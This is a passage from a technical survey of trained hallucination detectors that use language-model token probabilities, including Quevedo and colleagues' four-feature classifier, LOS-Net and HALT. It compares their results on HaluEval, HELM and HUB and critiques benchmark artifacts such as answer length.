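Supplying the passages helped with two models and hurt with the other two. The labels in this test record whether the answer is correct, but many applications need to know whether the document supports it. For example, if a report gives the wrong date for an event, a model can copy that date with near certainty. The report supports this answer even though it is false, and the answer's low entropy does not indicate the error.

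## How do small classifiers use a few probability features?

Anyone who uses an untrained score has to choose a measure, a rule for combining its values across tokens, and a threshold. The best choices differ between models and types of question. A small classifier can learn them from answers labeled right or wrong. It receives several measures for each answer and learns how much weight to give each one.

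In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024) built one of the simplest detectors of this kind, which reduces any answer to four numbers. They tested it on three very different datasets and reported where it failed.

### Four numbers per answer

The detector takes as input an answer and its prompt, such as a question or a document to summarise. A language model processes both under teacher forcing and outputs a probability distribution over its vocabulary for each token of the answer. In the table, p(w) is the probability of the token that appears in the answer, and p(max) and p(min) are the highest and lowest probabilities in that distribution.

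| Feature | Formula |
|---|---|
| Minimum token probability | smallest p(w) in the answer |
| Average token probability | mean of p(w) over the answer |
| Maximum deviation | largest p(max) − p(w) |
| Minimum spread | smallest p(max) − p(min) |

(The paper's prose describes the minimum spread as a maximum, but its name and formula both use the minimum.)

Suppose a language model could answer a question about the Australian capital with "It is Canberra" or "It is Sydney", with one token per word. "It" has a probability of 0.50 and "is" 0.90, and each is the most likely token at its position. At the third position, "Canberra" has a probability of 0.71 and "Sydney" 0.26. The probability of the least likely token, p(min), is almost zero in a real vocabulary, so we can set it to zero.

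| Feature | "It is Canberra" | "It is Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum token probability | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Average token probability | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Maximum deviation | 0 | 0.45 |
| Minimum spread | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The minimum spread is the same for both answers because it doesn't depend on which token the text contains. In practice it is the lowest probability that the top token has at any position in the answer. Quevedo and colleagues included it based on a theoretical argument that hallucinations occur when the top token is barely ahead of the others. The margin would measure that more directly, because the spread leaves out the second most likely token.

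If a model scores its own greedy answer, every token in it is the most probable one. The maximum deviation is then zero and the minimum spread nearly equals the minimum token probability, so the four features carry only as much information as two. The full set is useful mainly for sampled text and for text from another model. The features also discard the order of the tokens, which Shapiro and colleagues keep by using a sequence model.

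### From four numbers to a verdict

Quevedo and colleagues trained two classifiers on these features. One of them, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total s into a probability of hallucination, 1/(1 + exp(−s)). Suppose the constant is 1 and the weights, in the order of the table, are −2, −2, 3 and −1. The Sydney answer has a total of 0.22 and a probability of 0.56, and the Canberra answer has a total of −1.91 and a probability of 0.13. Training adjusts the constant and the four weights to fit the probabilities to the labels as well as possible.

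Because logistic regression uses a weighted sum of the features, its estimated risk can only rise or only fall as a feature rises. It can't learn that answers with a middling average probability are the risky ones, or that a low minimum probability matters only in short answers.

The other classifier is a neural network that can learn such patterns. It passes the four features through two hidden layers of 512 units each to a single output. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero. The network has about 266,000 parameters, very few next to a language model but many for four inputs. On most tasks the researchers trained it on 2,000 examples, so it had more than 130 parameters per example. That gives it ample capacity to fit any pattern that separates the labels, whether or not the pattern concerns truth.

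### Using another model's probabilities

The model that supplies the probabilities, which Quevedo and colleagues call the evaluator, can be different from the one that wrote the answer. They argue that a model with different training data may assign a low probability to an error when the original model did not. The maximum deviation is meant for this situation, since it measures the largest gap between the probability the evaluator assigns to its most likely token and the probability it assigns to the token in the answer.

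Four of the seven evaluators tested (OPT, GPT-J, Llama 2 Chat and Gemma) have 6 to 7 billion parameters. The large version of GPT-2 and two models built for tasks such as summarisation, BART and LED, are much smaller.

Other work supports the general idea. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) found that probabilities from a separate model, even a weaker one such as Llama 2 13B, usually predicted errors at least as well as the original model's stated confidence, although stated confidence is a weak baseline. *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2025) extends the approach to five evaluators. Its features include the entropy, the rank of the written token, the top 50 probabilities, and how much the evaluators' distributions differ.

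### Results on three benchmarks

The largest test used *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which pairs correct answers, dialogue replies and news summaries from existing datasets with plausible false versions written by ChatGPT. For example, one question asks for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The correct answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party".

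Quevedo and colleagues trained on 10% of each task's examples and tested on the other 90%. Half the examples were false, so guessing would score 0.50. The table gives the network's accuracy with and without the prompting text (the document, question or earlier dialogue).

| Evaluator | Summaries, with | Summaries, without | Questions, with | Questions, without | Dialogue, with | Dialogue, without |
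|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| BART | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| LED | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| OPT | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-J | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Gemma | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

(LED's 0.97 for summaries with the document is probably an error, since the paper also reports an F1 of 0.76 for it, and the two can't both be true of a balanced test.)

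With the prompting text, the best results are 98% on summaries, 95% on questions and 66% on dialogue. When Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge the same kinds of examples, it scored 59%, 63% and 72%. The comparison favours the classifier, however, because ChatGPT had no training on the benchmark.

The network sometimes did much better than logistic regression. With OPT as the evaluator, logistic regression reached 73% on summaries, while the network reached 98%. On questions with BART, the two were nearly equal, at 94% and 95%.

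HaluEval also contains 5,000 human-labelled ChatGPT responses to general queries. The network reached 81% accuracy on these but an F1 of only 1%, because it classified almost every response as free of hallucination. Only 977 of the responses contain a hallucination, so a rule that never flags anything is right 80.5% of the time. Quevedo and colleagues attribute the result to this imbalance but describe it backwards, as if only about 20% of responses were free of hallucination. They then trained on 500 responses of each kind. The best accuracy on the remaining 4,000 was 69%, while never flagging anything would have scored 88%. The four features were nearly useless on this part of HaluEval, which is the only part with naturally occurring errors.

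The classifiers did much better on HELM, another set of real model output, with 3,582 human-labeled sentences that six models wrote as continuations of Wikipedia articles. To test the classifiers on each model's sentences, Quevedo and colleagues trained them on the other five models' sentences. The table shows areas under the precision-recall curve, with Gemma as the evaluator throughout. MIND is a detector that uses a model's hidden states.

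| Writer of the sentences | Highest token entropy alone | Four features | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| GPT-J | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| OPT | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Mean | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Even with the best evaluator for each row, the four features beat MIND only on the sentences from Llama 2 Chat 13B, 0.64 to 0.60. Unlike the four-feature classifier, MIND also needs no human labels for training.

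On HELM, the model that wrote a sentence was not always the best at evaluating it. OPT was the best evaluator of its own sentences and Llama 2 Chat 7B was close to the best on its own, but GPT-J was the worst of the seven models at evaluating its own. The small models were often only a few points behind the large ones.

The True-False dataset was the hardest. It has 6,084 short statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, with no prompting text. Quevedo and colleagues trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. With Llama 2 Chat as the evaluator, accuracy averaged 53%, slightly below the 54% of a simple baseline using BERT, another language model. A classifier that uses hidden activations averaged 83%.

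This is likely because the features compare different statements on one absolute scale. A true sentence about an obscure town contains a name to which any model assigns a low probability, while a false sentence about Paris may contain only common words. The minimum and average probabilities then mostly measure how rare the words are. In HELM, the preceding article reduces this problem by making the right names more predictable.

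### High accuracy without the question

The HaluEval results have a serious flaw, which is visible in the columns for runs without the prompting text. With BART as the evaluator, the classifier was right 96% of the time without the question, even though nobody can tell whether "Conservative" or "Labour Party" is correct without knowing what was asked. On summaries, withholding the document raised accuracy for six of the seven evaluators, including BART, which went from 77% to 99%.

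Quevedo and colleagues first suspected that test data had leaked into training, but found no leak. They propose instead that the way Li and colleagues generated the examples left a statistical pattern in the text, which the classifier learned. The correct versions come from existing datasets and the false ones from ChatGPT, so the classifier can get nearly every label right just by telling the two sources apart. The results on HELM, where a language model wrote every sentence, are closer to what would be expected. With Gemma as the evaluator, removing the preceding text lowered the mean score from 0.74 to 0.72.

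Length is probably part of the pattern. Li and colleagues told ChatGPT to make each false answer only about five words longer than the correct one, but that is a large difference when the correct answer is a single name. According to *Chainpoll* (2023), the false answers in the question set average 66 characters and the correct ones 14. About 90% of the correct answers have fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. A rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore be right about 92% of the time, close to the 95% the network achieved with BART.

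All four features depend on answer length, although none of them counts tokens. If each token independently has a 10% chance of falling below some low probability, the minimum falls below it in 27% of three-token answers and 79% of fifteen-token answers. A longer answer also contains more words that are easy to predict, which raises its average token probability.

In the logistic regression using GPT-J on summaries, an increase of 0.1 in the average token probability roughly doubled the odds of the positive class, which appears to be hallucination, judging by the results on general queries. If so, the classifier rated text as more likely to be hallucinated when GPT-J gave it a higher probability, the opposite of what a measure of uncertainty should do. This would make sense if the classifier was recognising ChatGPT's fluent prose among summaries from a news dataset.

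Length can mislead on ordinary model output too. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) studied answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to three sets of factual questions, and found that simple statistics of answer length often matched or beat hallucination detectors such as semantic entropy. It attributes this partly to labels from ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model gives a correct ten-word sentence containing that name, precision is 0.1 and recall is 1. The F1 score is therefore 0.18, below the usual cut-off of 0.3, so the correct sentence is labelled a hallucination.

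For Mistral on one dataset, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.85 with these labels but 0.58 when GPT-4o mini judged the answers. A classifier trained on such labels would learn to flag long answers and would look accurate in any test that used the same labels.

### What the combination adds over one feature

Quevedo and colleagues also trained the network on one feature at a time. The table shows accuracy on HaluEval, averaged over the evaluators GPT-J, BART and Llama 2 Chat.

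| Features | Summaries | Questions | Dialogue | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Average token probability | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Maximum deviation | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Minimum spread | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Combining all four features scores eight points higher than using the best single feature for all nine pairs of task and evaluator. But choosing the best single feature for each pair scores only about 1.6 points lower than the combination on average, and slightly higher in three cases. With GPT-J on summaries, the average token probability alone scores 98%, the same as all four features, while the minimum token probability scores 50%. With BART on the same task, the minimum scores 79% and the average 64%.

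Most of the benefit therefore comes from selecting the right feature for the setting, and little comes from combining features. The classifier is still useful, because without labels nobody knows which feature to select. The exact sizes of these gains are not very reliable, though, because on this benchmark they partly reflect how well each feature separates ChatGPT's writing from the reference answers. The 12-point gain over maximum entropy on HELM is better evidence, although it may also reflect the choice of evaluator.

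### Using the whole distribution at one token

A classifier could instead take the entire softmax output and learn its own features. Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024) tried this in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, training a network with one hidden layer of 256 units on the distribution at the first generated token. Six open models of 6.7 to 40 billion parameters answered questions from TriviaQA and from a set of facts about capitals, company founders and birthplaces. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, a rule that agreed with human judgment in 98 of 100 cases.

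Across the 24 pairs of model and dataset, the AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.72, with a mean of 0.65. Classifiers that used attention scores or hidden activations from the last layer averaged 0.71 and 0.73, respectively. The entropy of the distribution was usually higher for wrong answers, but the difference was small and inconsistent. A classifier that combined the softmax output, both internal signals and a measure of each input word's importance did no better than the separate classifiers.

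These results are no better than those of some untrained scores. On TriviaQA, Gabriel and Wang's first-token confidence had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.79, compared with 0.60 to 0.71 for Snyder and colleagues' classifier. The models differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the choice of token may explain the gap. Snyder and colleagues used the first token, which was nearly always a line break, whereas Gabriel and Wang skipped formatting and read the distribution where the answer began. Surprisingly, the distribution at a line break still carries some information about the answer. Snyder and colleagues point out that the model has already processed the whole question by then.

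The number of inputs is another difficulty. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the first layer alone would have 12.8 million weights, and each dataset had at most about 8,000 training questions. Entropy and margin depend only on the shape of the distribution. A network that receives the raw probabilities has to learn to ignore which words are likely from a few thousand examples, and may also learn which topics produce errors.

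### Adding other kinds of evidence

Classifiers can also combine output probabilities with other information. In *Detecting Hallucinations in LLM Responses Using Token-Level Log-Probability Signals*, Eliseev and Maksimova (2026) added the words of the prompt and answer. They trained a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, on about 68,000 responses from Mistral 7B, and it reached an AUROC of 0.88. Its most important features were summary statistics of the log-probabilities, such as the mean, minimum and standard deviation.

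Their selection of examples probably inflated that importance. The source data had 21 responses per prompt, and they kept up to four: the one generated at temperature zero, and those with the lowest, median and highest risk by a formula based on log-probabilities. This over-represents extreme values of the features under test. They also do not report keeping all the responses to a prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the forest may have been tested on prompts it was trained on. The labels came from a judge model and a similarity score, with no human check.

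#### How often the words occur in the training data

Models make many errors on rare facts, so how often a subject appears in the training data might indicate risks that the probabilities don't. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested this with RedPajama, an open model family whose 1.3-trillion-token training set is public. They counted how often short sequences of tokens from each question and answer appear in that data, and combined the counts with the average log-probabilities of the question and the answer.

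The table shows accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model on test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The ranges are standard deviations over five runs.

| Questions | Classifier | Answer log-probability only | With question log-probability and counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Neural network | 0.776 ± 0.023 | 0.781 ± 0.018 |
| CoQA | Small decision tree | 0.712 ± 0.012 | 0.728 ± 0.010 |
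| NQ-Open | Small decision tree | 0.588 ± 0.076 | 0.727 ± 0.057 |

On TriviaQA the gain is half a point, well within the variation between runs. A single threshold on the answer's log-probability scored 0.762, so neither the network nor the counts added much. This may be because the log-probability already reflects how familiar the model is with the subject.

The gain on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, was large because the model sometimes wrote "Q:" instead of an answer, copying the prompt's layout, and the counts gave these outputs a distinctive value. One branch of the tree isolated 57 wrong answers, including cases of this kind. A simple check for empty answers could catch many of them without an index of a trillion tokens. The log-probability tree was also a weak comparison, since a single threshold on the same feature scored 0.642.

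#### Agreement between sampled answers

Semantic entropy is the most promising addition. It misses errors that every sampled answer repeats, but token probabilities may still reveal them. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how common such errors are with GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. All the samples agreed for between 39% (ambiguous questions) and 99% (financial summaries) of wrong answers. Among answers on which all the samples agreed, token uncertainty was typically higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, 21–56% of these wrong answers had less token uncertainty than the median right answer.

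One stacked classifier samples ten answers to a question and computes dozens of token features for each, including entropies, margins, changes between tokens and answer length. It summarises these across the ten answers, adds measures of semantic disagreement, compresses everything to at most 15 numbers, and applies logistic regression. It was trained and tested on each dataset separately, with 30 to 200 questions per dataset.

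The stacked classifier had the highest AUROC, or tied for it, in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, and its best variant was within 0.05 of the highest in 20. The table shows a more demanding comparison, between one fixed version of the classifier and the paper's untrained score, TopK. TopK adds the average token entropy to the variance of the answers' mean log-probabilities.

| Dataset | GPT-4.1 mini, TopK | GPT-4.1 mini, stacked | GPT-5.4, TopK | GPT-5.4, stacked |
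|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Financial summaries | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| HotpotQA | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| SQuAD | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Long documents | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

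For GPT-4.1 mini, the stacked classifier's higher average comes entirely from SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage. Without that dataset, both methods average about 0.66. SQuAD is the only dataset on which the two methods' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Response length was the strongest feature there, but Pawar and colleagues warn that this may reflect the format of the task, since correct SQuAD answers are short extracts.

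With GPT-5.4, TopK was ahead on five of the seven datasets, even though the interface returned only one candidate per token. This made the entropy term zero, so the score measured only how much the average log-probability varied between answers. On the finance and law questions with GPT-4.1 mini, raising the number of candidates per token from one to three increased the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.72 for TopK and from 0.63 to 0.74 for the stacked classifier, and further candidates added little.

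## What does a detector gain from reading the whole sequence of distributions?

Quevedo and colleagues' four features omit the position of each doubtful token and most of the shape of each distribution. A neural network can instead take the probabilities at every token as input and learn which patterns accompany errors, as three recent detectors do. LOS-Net uses the sorted probabilities at each token, HALT adds hand-made features and processes the tokens in order, and GURI also uses the identities of the candidate tokens. All three outperformed simple scores in their designers' experiments, although some of those scores were weak baselines.

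### LOS-Net

The input to LOS-Net, as Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Beyond Next Token Probabilities*, starts as a table with one row for each token of the answer and one column for each entry in the vocabulary. For a 100-token answer from Llama 3.1, that is 12.8 million probabilities. LOS-Net processes them in five steps:

1. Sort each row from highest to lowest and keep the K largest probabilities (1,000 in the main experiments).
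2. Multiply each shortened row by a learned matrix, which compresses it further.
3. Append the probability of the written token and its rank.
4. Pass the rows to a small transformer, which updates each row with information from the others.
5. Convert the result into one score for the whole answer.

If the model writes "Sydney" in the Australian example, the row for that token holds 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. LOS-Net adds the written token's probability, 0.26, and its rank, 1. Sorting makes rows from different models comparable, because the first column always holds the top probability. It also removes the candidates' names. LOS-Net has about one million parameters and takes roughly a hundred-thousandth of a second per answer.

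Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested LOS-Net on answers from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to three sets of questions: HotpotQA without its passages, Movies (which actor played a given role) and IMDB (whether a film review is positive or negative). They trained a separate detector for each pair of model and dataset. They also trained a transformer that receives only the written token's probability and rank, to measure what the rest of the distribution adds. The table shows AUROCs, and the activation probe in it is a classifier that uses hidden states.

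| Detector | Mistral, HotpotQA | Mistral, IMDB | Mistral, Movies | Llama, HotpotQA | Llama, IMDB | Llama, Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.630 | 0.540 | 0.610 | 0.610 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.677 | 0.624 | 0.702 | 0.656 | 0.750 | 0.723 |
| Trained on written tokens only | 0.697 | 0.896 | 0.679 | 0.667 | 0.855 | 0.759 |
| LOS-Net | 0.729 | 0.947 | 0.722 | 0.726 | 0.906 | 0.774 |
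| Activation probe | 0.730 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.780 |

LOS-Net beats every other output-based detector, but much of its advantage over the average probability comes from training rather than from the full distributions. On HotpotQA and Movies, the mean AUROC is 0.645 for the average probability, 0.701 for the network trained on written tokens and 0.738 for LOS-Net. Semantic entropy reaches 0.689 on the same datasets without labelled answers. The comparison omits entropy at the first token of the answer, which did well in Gabriel and Wang's tests.

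On IMDB, unusually, training on the written tokens alone raises the AUROC for Mistral from 0.540 to 0.896. The model can give only two verdicts on a review, and it may be wrong more often with one than with the other. If the two verdicts typically have different probabilities, a trained detector could use that difference to predict errors, whereas an average could not. Bar-Shalom and colleagues did not test this explanation.

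LOS-Net also beats the activation probe on IMDB, which is surprising because output probabilities can't contain information that the hidden states lack. The probe probably does worse because it uses less of the available information. An ordinary probe processes one vector from one chosen token and layer, as Fabrizio and Guy explain in *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out with Deep Learning*, while LOS-Net covers the whole answer.

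The full distributions helped more in detecting whether a book excerpt was in a model's training data than in detecting wrong answers. Across four models, LOS-Net's AUROC on book excerpts was on average 12.5 points higher than that of the transformer trained on written tokens, compared with 4.2 points across the six comparisons on wrong answers. The alternatives to the written tokens may therefore reveal more about a model's familiarity with a text than about whether an answer is right. However, the books outside the training data all came out after 2023, so a detector could also respond to differences in subject or style.

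### The proof that LOS-Net can imitate earlier scores

Bar-Shalom and colleagues prove that their network can reproduce many hand-made scores. They first write those scores in a common form, called a gated scoring function:

R = Σ g(i) × [κ(i) ≥ T]

Here g(i) is the weight of token i, κ(i) is a value that determines whether the token counts, and T is a threshold. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. All three quantities can depend on the probabilities in the whole answer.

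Suppose a model answers "The capital of Australia is Sydney", with token probabilities of 0.90, 0.90, 0.99, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.26. If every token passes the gate and each weight is ln p(i)/6, R is the mean log-probability, −0.27. If only the least likely token passes and its weight is ln p(i), R is the minimum log-probability, −1.35. Min-K% falls between the two, because only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities pass. Average entropy also fits the formula, because a weight can depend on the full distribution at its token.

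The proof relies on the known theorem that a large enough transformer can approximate any continuous function of a bounded input sequence. A gated score jumps when a token crosses the threshold, so it is not continuous, but a continuous function can follow it closely except in a narrow region around the jump. A transformer can approximate that continuous function for each token, and its final layers can add up the results. The average error can therefore be made as small as one likes, although the error for an answer right at the threshold may remain large.

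This means that, for each of these scores, some setting of the parameters imitates it. The theorem does not guarantee that one million parameters are enough or that training will find the right setting. It covers only scores that depend on one answer's probabilities, so it excludes semantic entropy, which compares several answers.

### How HALT treats an answer as a time series

Shapiro and colleagues designed HALT for the shorter lists of log-probabilities that commercial interfaces return. At each token, it takes 20 log-probabilities, one for the written token and 19 for the leading alternatives. It adds five features: their average, the written token's rank, the entropy of the list, the entropy over the alternatives, and the change in binary entropy (the written token versus everything else) since the previous token. A 100-token answer becomes a series of 100 steps with 25 numbers each.

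A small network first expands the 25 numbers to 128. A recurrent network then processes the tokens in order, updating a running summary at each one. HALT uses gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which learned gates control how much of the old summary to keep. It processes the answer forwards and backwards, so the summary at each token reflects the text on both sides. A later token can change the assessment of an earlier one, but HALT can only run once the answer is finished.

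The last step ranks the tokens by the magnitude of their summaries, averages the summaries of the top 15% and converts the result into a probability of hallucination. This assumes that errors are local, so most tokens in a wrong answer are uninformative. Averaging over all the tokens instead lowered macro-F1 on the validation data by only 1.8 points, so the selection contributes little. The complete detector has about five million parameters and trains in under half an hour on one processor.

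### The HUB benchmark

Shapiro and colleagues built a benchmark called HUB by sorting responses from existing datasets into ten task clusters. HALT trains on about 60,000 responses from four clusters: chat, question answering, summarisation, and data-to-text (turning structured records into prose). The other six clusters appear only in the validation and test data.

HUB uses a broad definition of hallucination that includes mistakes in reasoning. In one example, a response counts a carrot as a fruit and then adds up the fruits incorrectly. The labels come from the original datasets, and the researchers agreed with about 90% of those they checked in the reasoning clusters.

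The responses came from many sources, so Shapiro and colleagues ran each one through Llama 3.1 8B with teacher forcing to obtain the log-probabilities. HALT's scores on HUB therefore measure how well it separates right from wrong responses using Llama's log-probabilities for existing text, rather than how well it detects Llama's uncertainty about its own answers.

About three quarters of the training responses come from HaluEval, where Quevedo and colleagues' classifier often did better without the question or document. HALT could learn the same statistical pattern from those responses. The six clusters outside the training data are a better test because they contain no HaluEval responses.

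### What processing each token separately adds

Shapiro and colleagues trained several types of model on the same data. Two received only summary statistics for the whole response, and the others received the full series. The table shows macro-F1 over the pooled test set.

| Input | Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | Boosted decision trees | 0.418 |
| Summary statistics | Logistic regression | 0.430 |
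| Full series | Convolutional network | 0.565 |
| Full series | Forward-only GRU | 0.600 |
| Full series | Rebuilt LOS-Net, K = 20 | 0.613 |
| Full series | Transformer | 0.618 |
| Full series | Two-way GRU (HALT) | 0.670 |

The 24-point gap between logistic regression and HALT is less decisive than it looks, because logistic regression scored only 0.430, and Shapiro and colleagues calculate that random verdicts in the right proportions would score 0.507 on this test. Their threshold on a single statistic, the average change in two-way entropy, scored 0.480, higher than either classifier that used summary statistics.

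The low macro-F1 scores probably arise because HUB applies a single threshold to tasks with very different typical probabilities. The share of wrong responses also varies, from 29% to 80% across the test clusters. A score can rank responses well within each task and still fall on the same side of the threshold for every response in a task. On algorithmic reasoning, for example, average entropy has a macro-F1 of 0.242, exactly what a detector would score by flagging every response, because 32% of them are wrong.

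HALT's gains are much smaller when measured by AUROC, which needs no threshold. On RAGTruth, a set of responses based on supplied documents, HALT scores 0.707, about four points above the average entropy over the alternatives (0.663). On FAVA, which covers questions that require a lot of knowledge, HALT scores 0.613, about seven points above the best simple average (0.539).

It is also unclear how much token order matters. A model that receives each token separately can find one very uncertain token that an average would hide, even if it ignores order. Shuffling the tokens before training would separate the effect of order from the effect of seeing individual tokens, but Shapiro and colleagues do not report such a test. They did test length, which alone predicts the labels with an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT.

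It is also unclear whether a GRU is generally better than a transformer for this purpose. Shapiro and colleagues retuned the rebuilt LOS-Net for their benchmark, but it still used only 20 probabilities per token, compared with 1,000 in the original. The original LOS-Net did better than HALT on Movies, but only LOS-Net had trained on that dataset. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detection across many kinds of generated text, does not answer the question because its only grey-box detectors are likelihood-based scores such as perplexity.

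### Which features matter

In another experiment, Shapiro and colleagues started with the 20 log-probabilities and added the five features one at a time.

| Input to the network | Macro-F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 log-probabilities | 0.616 | |
| + their average | 0.618 | +0.002 |
| + entropy over the alternatives | 0.647 | +0.029 |
| + rank of the written token | 0.657 | +0.010 |
| + entropy of the whole list | 0.660 | +0.003 |
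| + change in two-way entropy | 0.670 | +0.010 |

Removing the log-probabilities and keeping all five features gives 0.638.

The features add no new information, since each is a function of log-probabilities that the network already has. They help because the network doesn't have to learn the formulas from 60,000 examples. Entropy over the alternatives helps most. The small changes are hard to interpret, because a feature's apparent contribution depends on which ones the researchers added before it. Entropy of the whole list might have helped more if they had added it first.

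HALT's network relies on many inputs at once. In an analysis of input influence, several log-probabilities from the middle and end of the list affected the output more than the log-probability of the written token did. The most influential input had only about 1.6 times the influence of the tenth most influential.

### How many candidates are enough

Both groups varied K, the number of probabilities per token. The table gives HALT's macro-F1 on HUB and LOS-Net's AUROC on Mistral's answers to HotpotQA. A dash means the group did not report that value.

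| K | HALT, macro-F1 | LOS-Net, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.593 | – |
| 5 | 0.635 | – |
| 10 | 0.658 | 0.718 |
| 15 | 0.661 | – |
| 20 | 0.670 | – |
| 50 | – | 0.719 |
| 100 | – | 0.723 |
| 500 | – | 0.727 |
| 1,000 | – | 0.729 |

With K = 1, HALT has only the written token's log-probability at each step, yet it gets about half of its full improvement over guessing. Most of the remaining improvement comes from the next nine candidates. For LOS-Net, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 adds about one point, because the top ten already hold 99.5% of the probability on average in that experiment.

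These results are encouraging for users of commercial interfaces that return 20 candidates or fewer. They also agree with Pawar and colleagues' finding that candidates beyond the third added little with GPT-4.1 mini. Neither group reports separate results for tokens with the flattest distributions, so it is still unclear whether the tail matters there.

### Probabilities compared with text

A detector could score well on HUB by recognising the style of wrong responses, without using probabilities. To test this, Shapiro and colleagues trained a text classifier on the same responses as HALT, using ModernBERT, a language model with about 150 million parameters, 30 times as many as HALT. They also included LettuceDetect, an existing hallucination detector built on ModernBERT and trained on RAGTruth.

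The table shows macro-F1 for each cluster. The simple-scores column reports the best of four averaged measures on each cluster, so it slightly overstates how well those measures perform.

| Cluster | In HALT's training data | Best simple score | LettuceDetect | Text classifier | HALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Yes | 0.374 | 0.415 | 0.600 | 0.602 |
| Data-to-text | Yes | 0.422 | 0.834 | 0.601 | 0.729 |
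| Question answering | Yes | 0.494 | 0.773 | 0.710 | 0.741 |
| Summarisation | Yes | 0.450 | 0.597 | 0.596 | 0.669 |
| Algorithmic reasoning | No | 0.264 | 0.242 | 0.431 | 0.768 |
| Code generation | No | 0.667 | 0.381 | 0.462 | 0.477 |
| Commonsense reasoning | No | 0.352 | 0.411 | 0.534 | 0.567 |
| Mathematical reasoning | No | 0.670 | 0.418 | 0.541 | 0.727 |
| Symbolic reasoning | No | 0.249 | 0.334 | 0.586 | 0.654 |
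| World knowledge | No | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.528 | 0.769 |
| All responses pooled | | 0.480 | 0.640 | 0.619 | 0.670 |

HALT beats the text classifier in every cluster, and by the widest margins on algorithmic reasoning and world knowledge, which neither was trained on. This is the best evidence that the log-probabilities contain information that isn't obvious from the text. However, the two score about the same on chat, and the text classifier comes within about five points of HALT over all the responses, so the wording alone predicts many of the labels.

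HALT performs worse than LettuceDetect on data-to-text and question answering. The gap on data-to-text is easy to understand, since all the test responses in that cluster come from RAGTruth. A text model can also compare a response with the record it is supposed to describe, which HALT can't do because it receives no words.

HALT fails most clearly on code generation, where it scores 0.477, which is worse than guessing. A simple threshold on the average entropy over the alternatives scores 0.667. The training data contain no cluster of code, and the patterns that HALT learned from prose may not apply to code.

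The high score on world knowledge is the least reliable one. Only 12 of the 238 validation responses in that cluster are correct, compared with 36 of the 182 test responses, so the share of wrong responses falls from 95% to 80%. Shapiro and colleagues chose the threshold on all ten clusters together, so those 12 responses did not determine it. But their 95% confidence intervals for the smallest clusters extend 5 to 12 points on either side, which makes the ranking of those clusters uncertain.

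The same design worked when other models supplied the probabilities. Shapiro and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of eight models, from SmolLM with 360 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.593 for the smallest model to 0.670 for Llama 3.1 8B, and was 0.659 for the 70B model. Larger models did not consistently give better results, although the researchers had tuned the settings on the 8B model.

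### GURI and the names of the candidates

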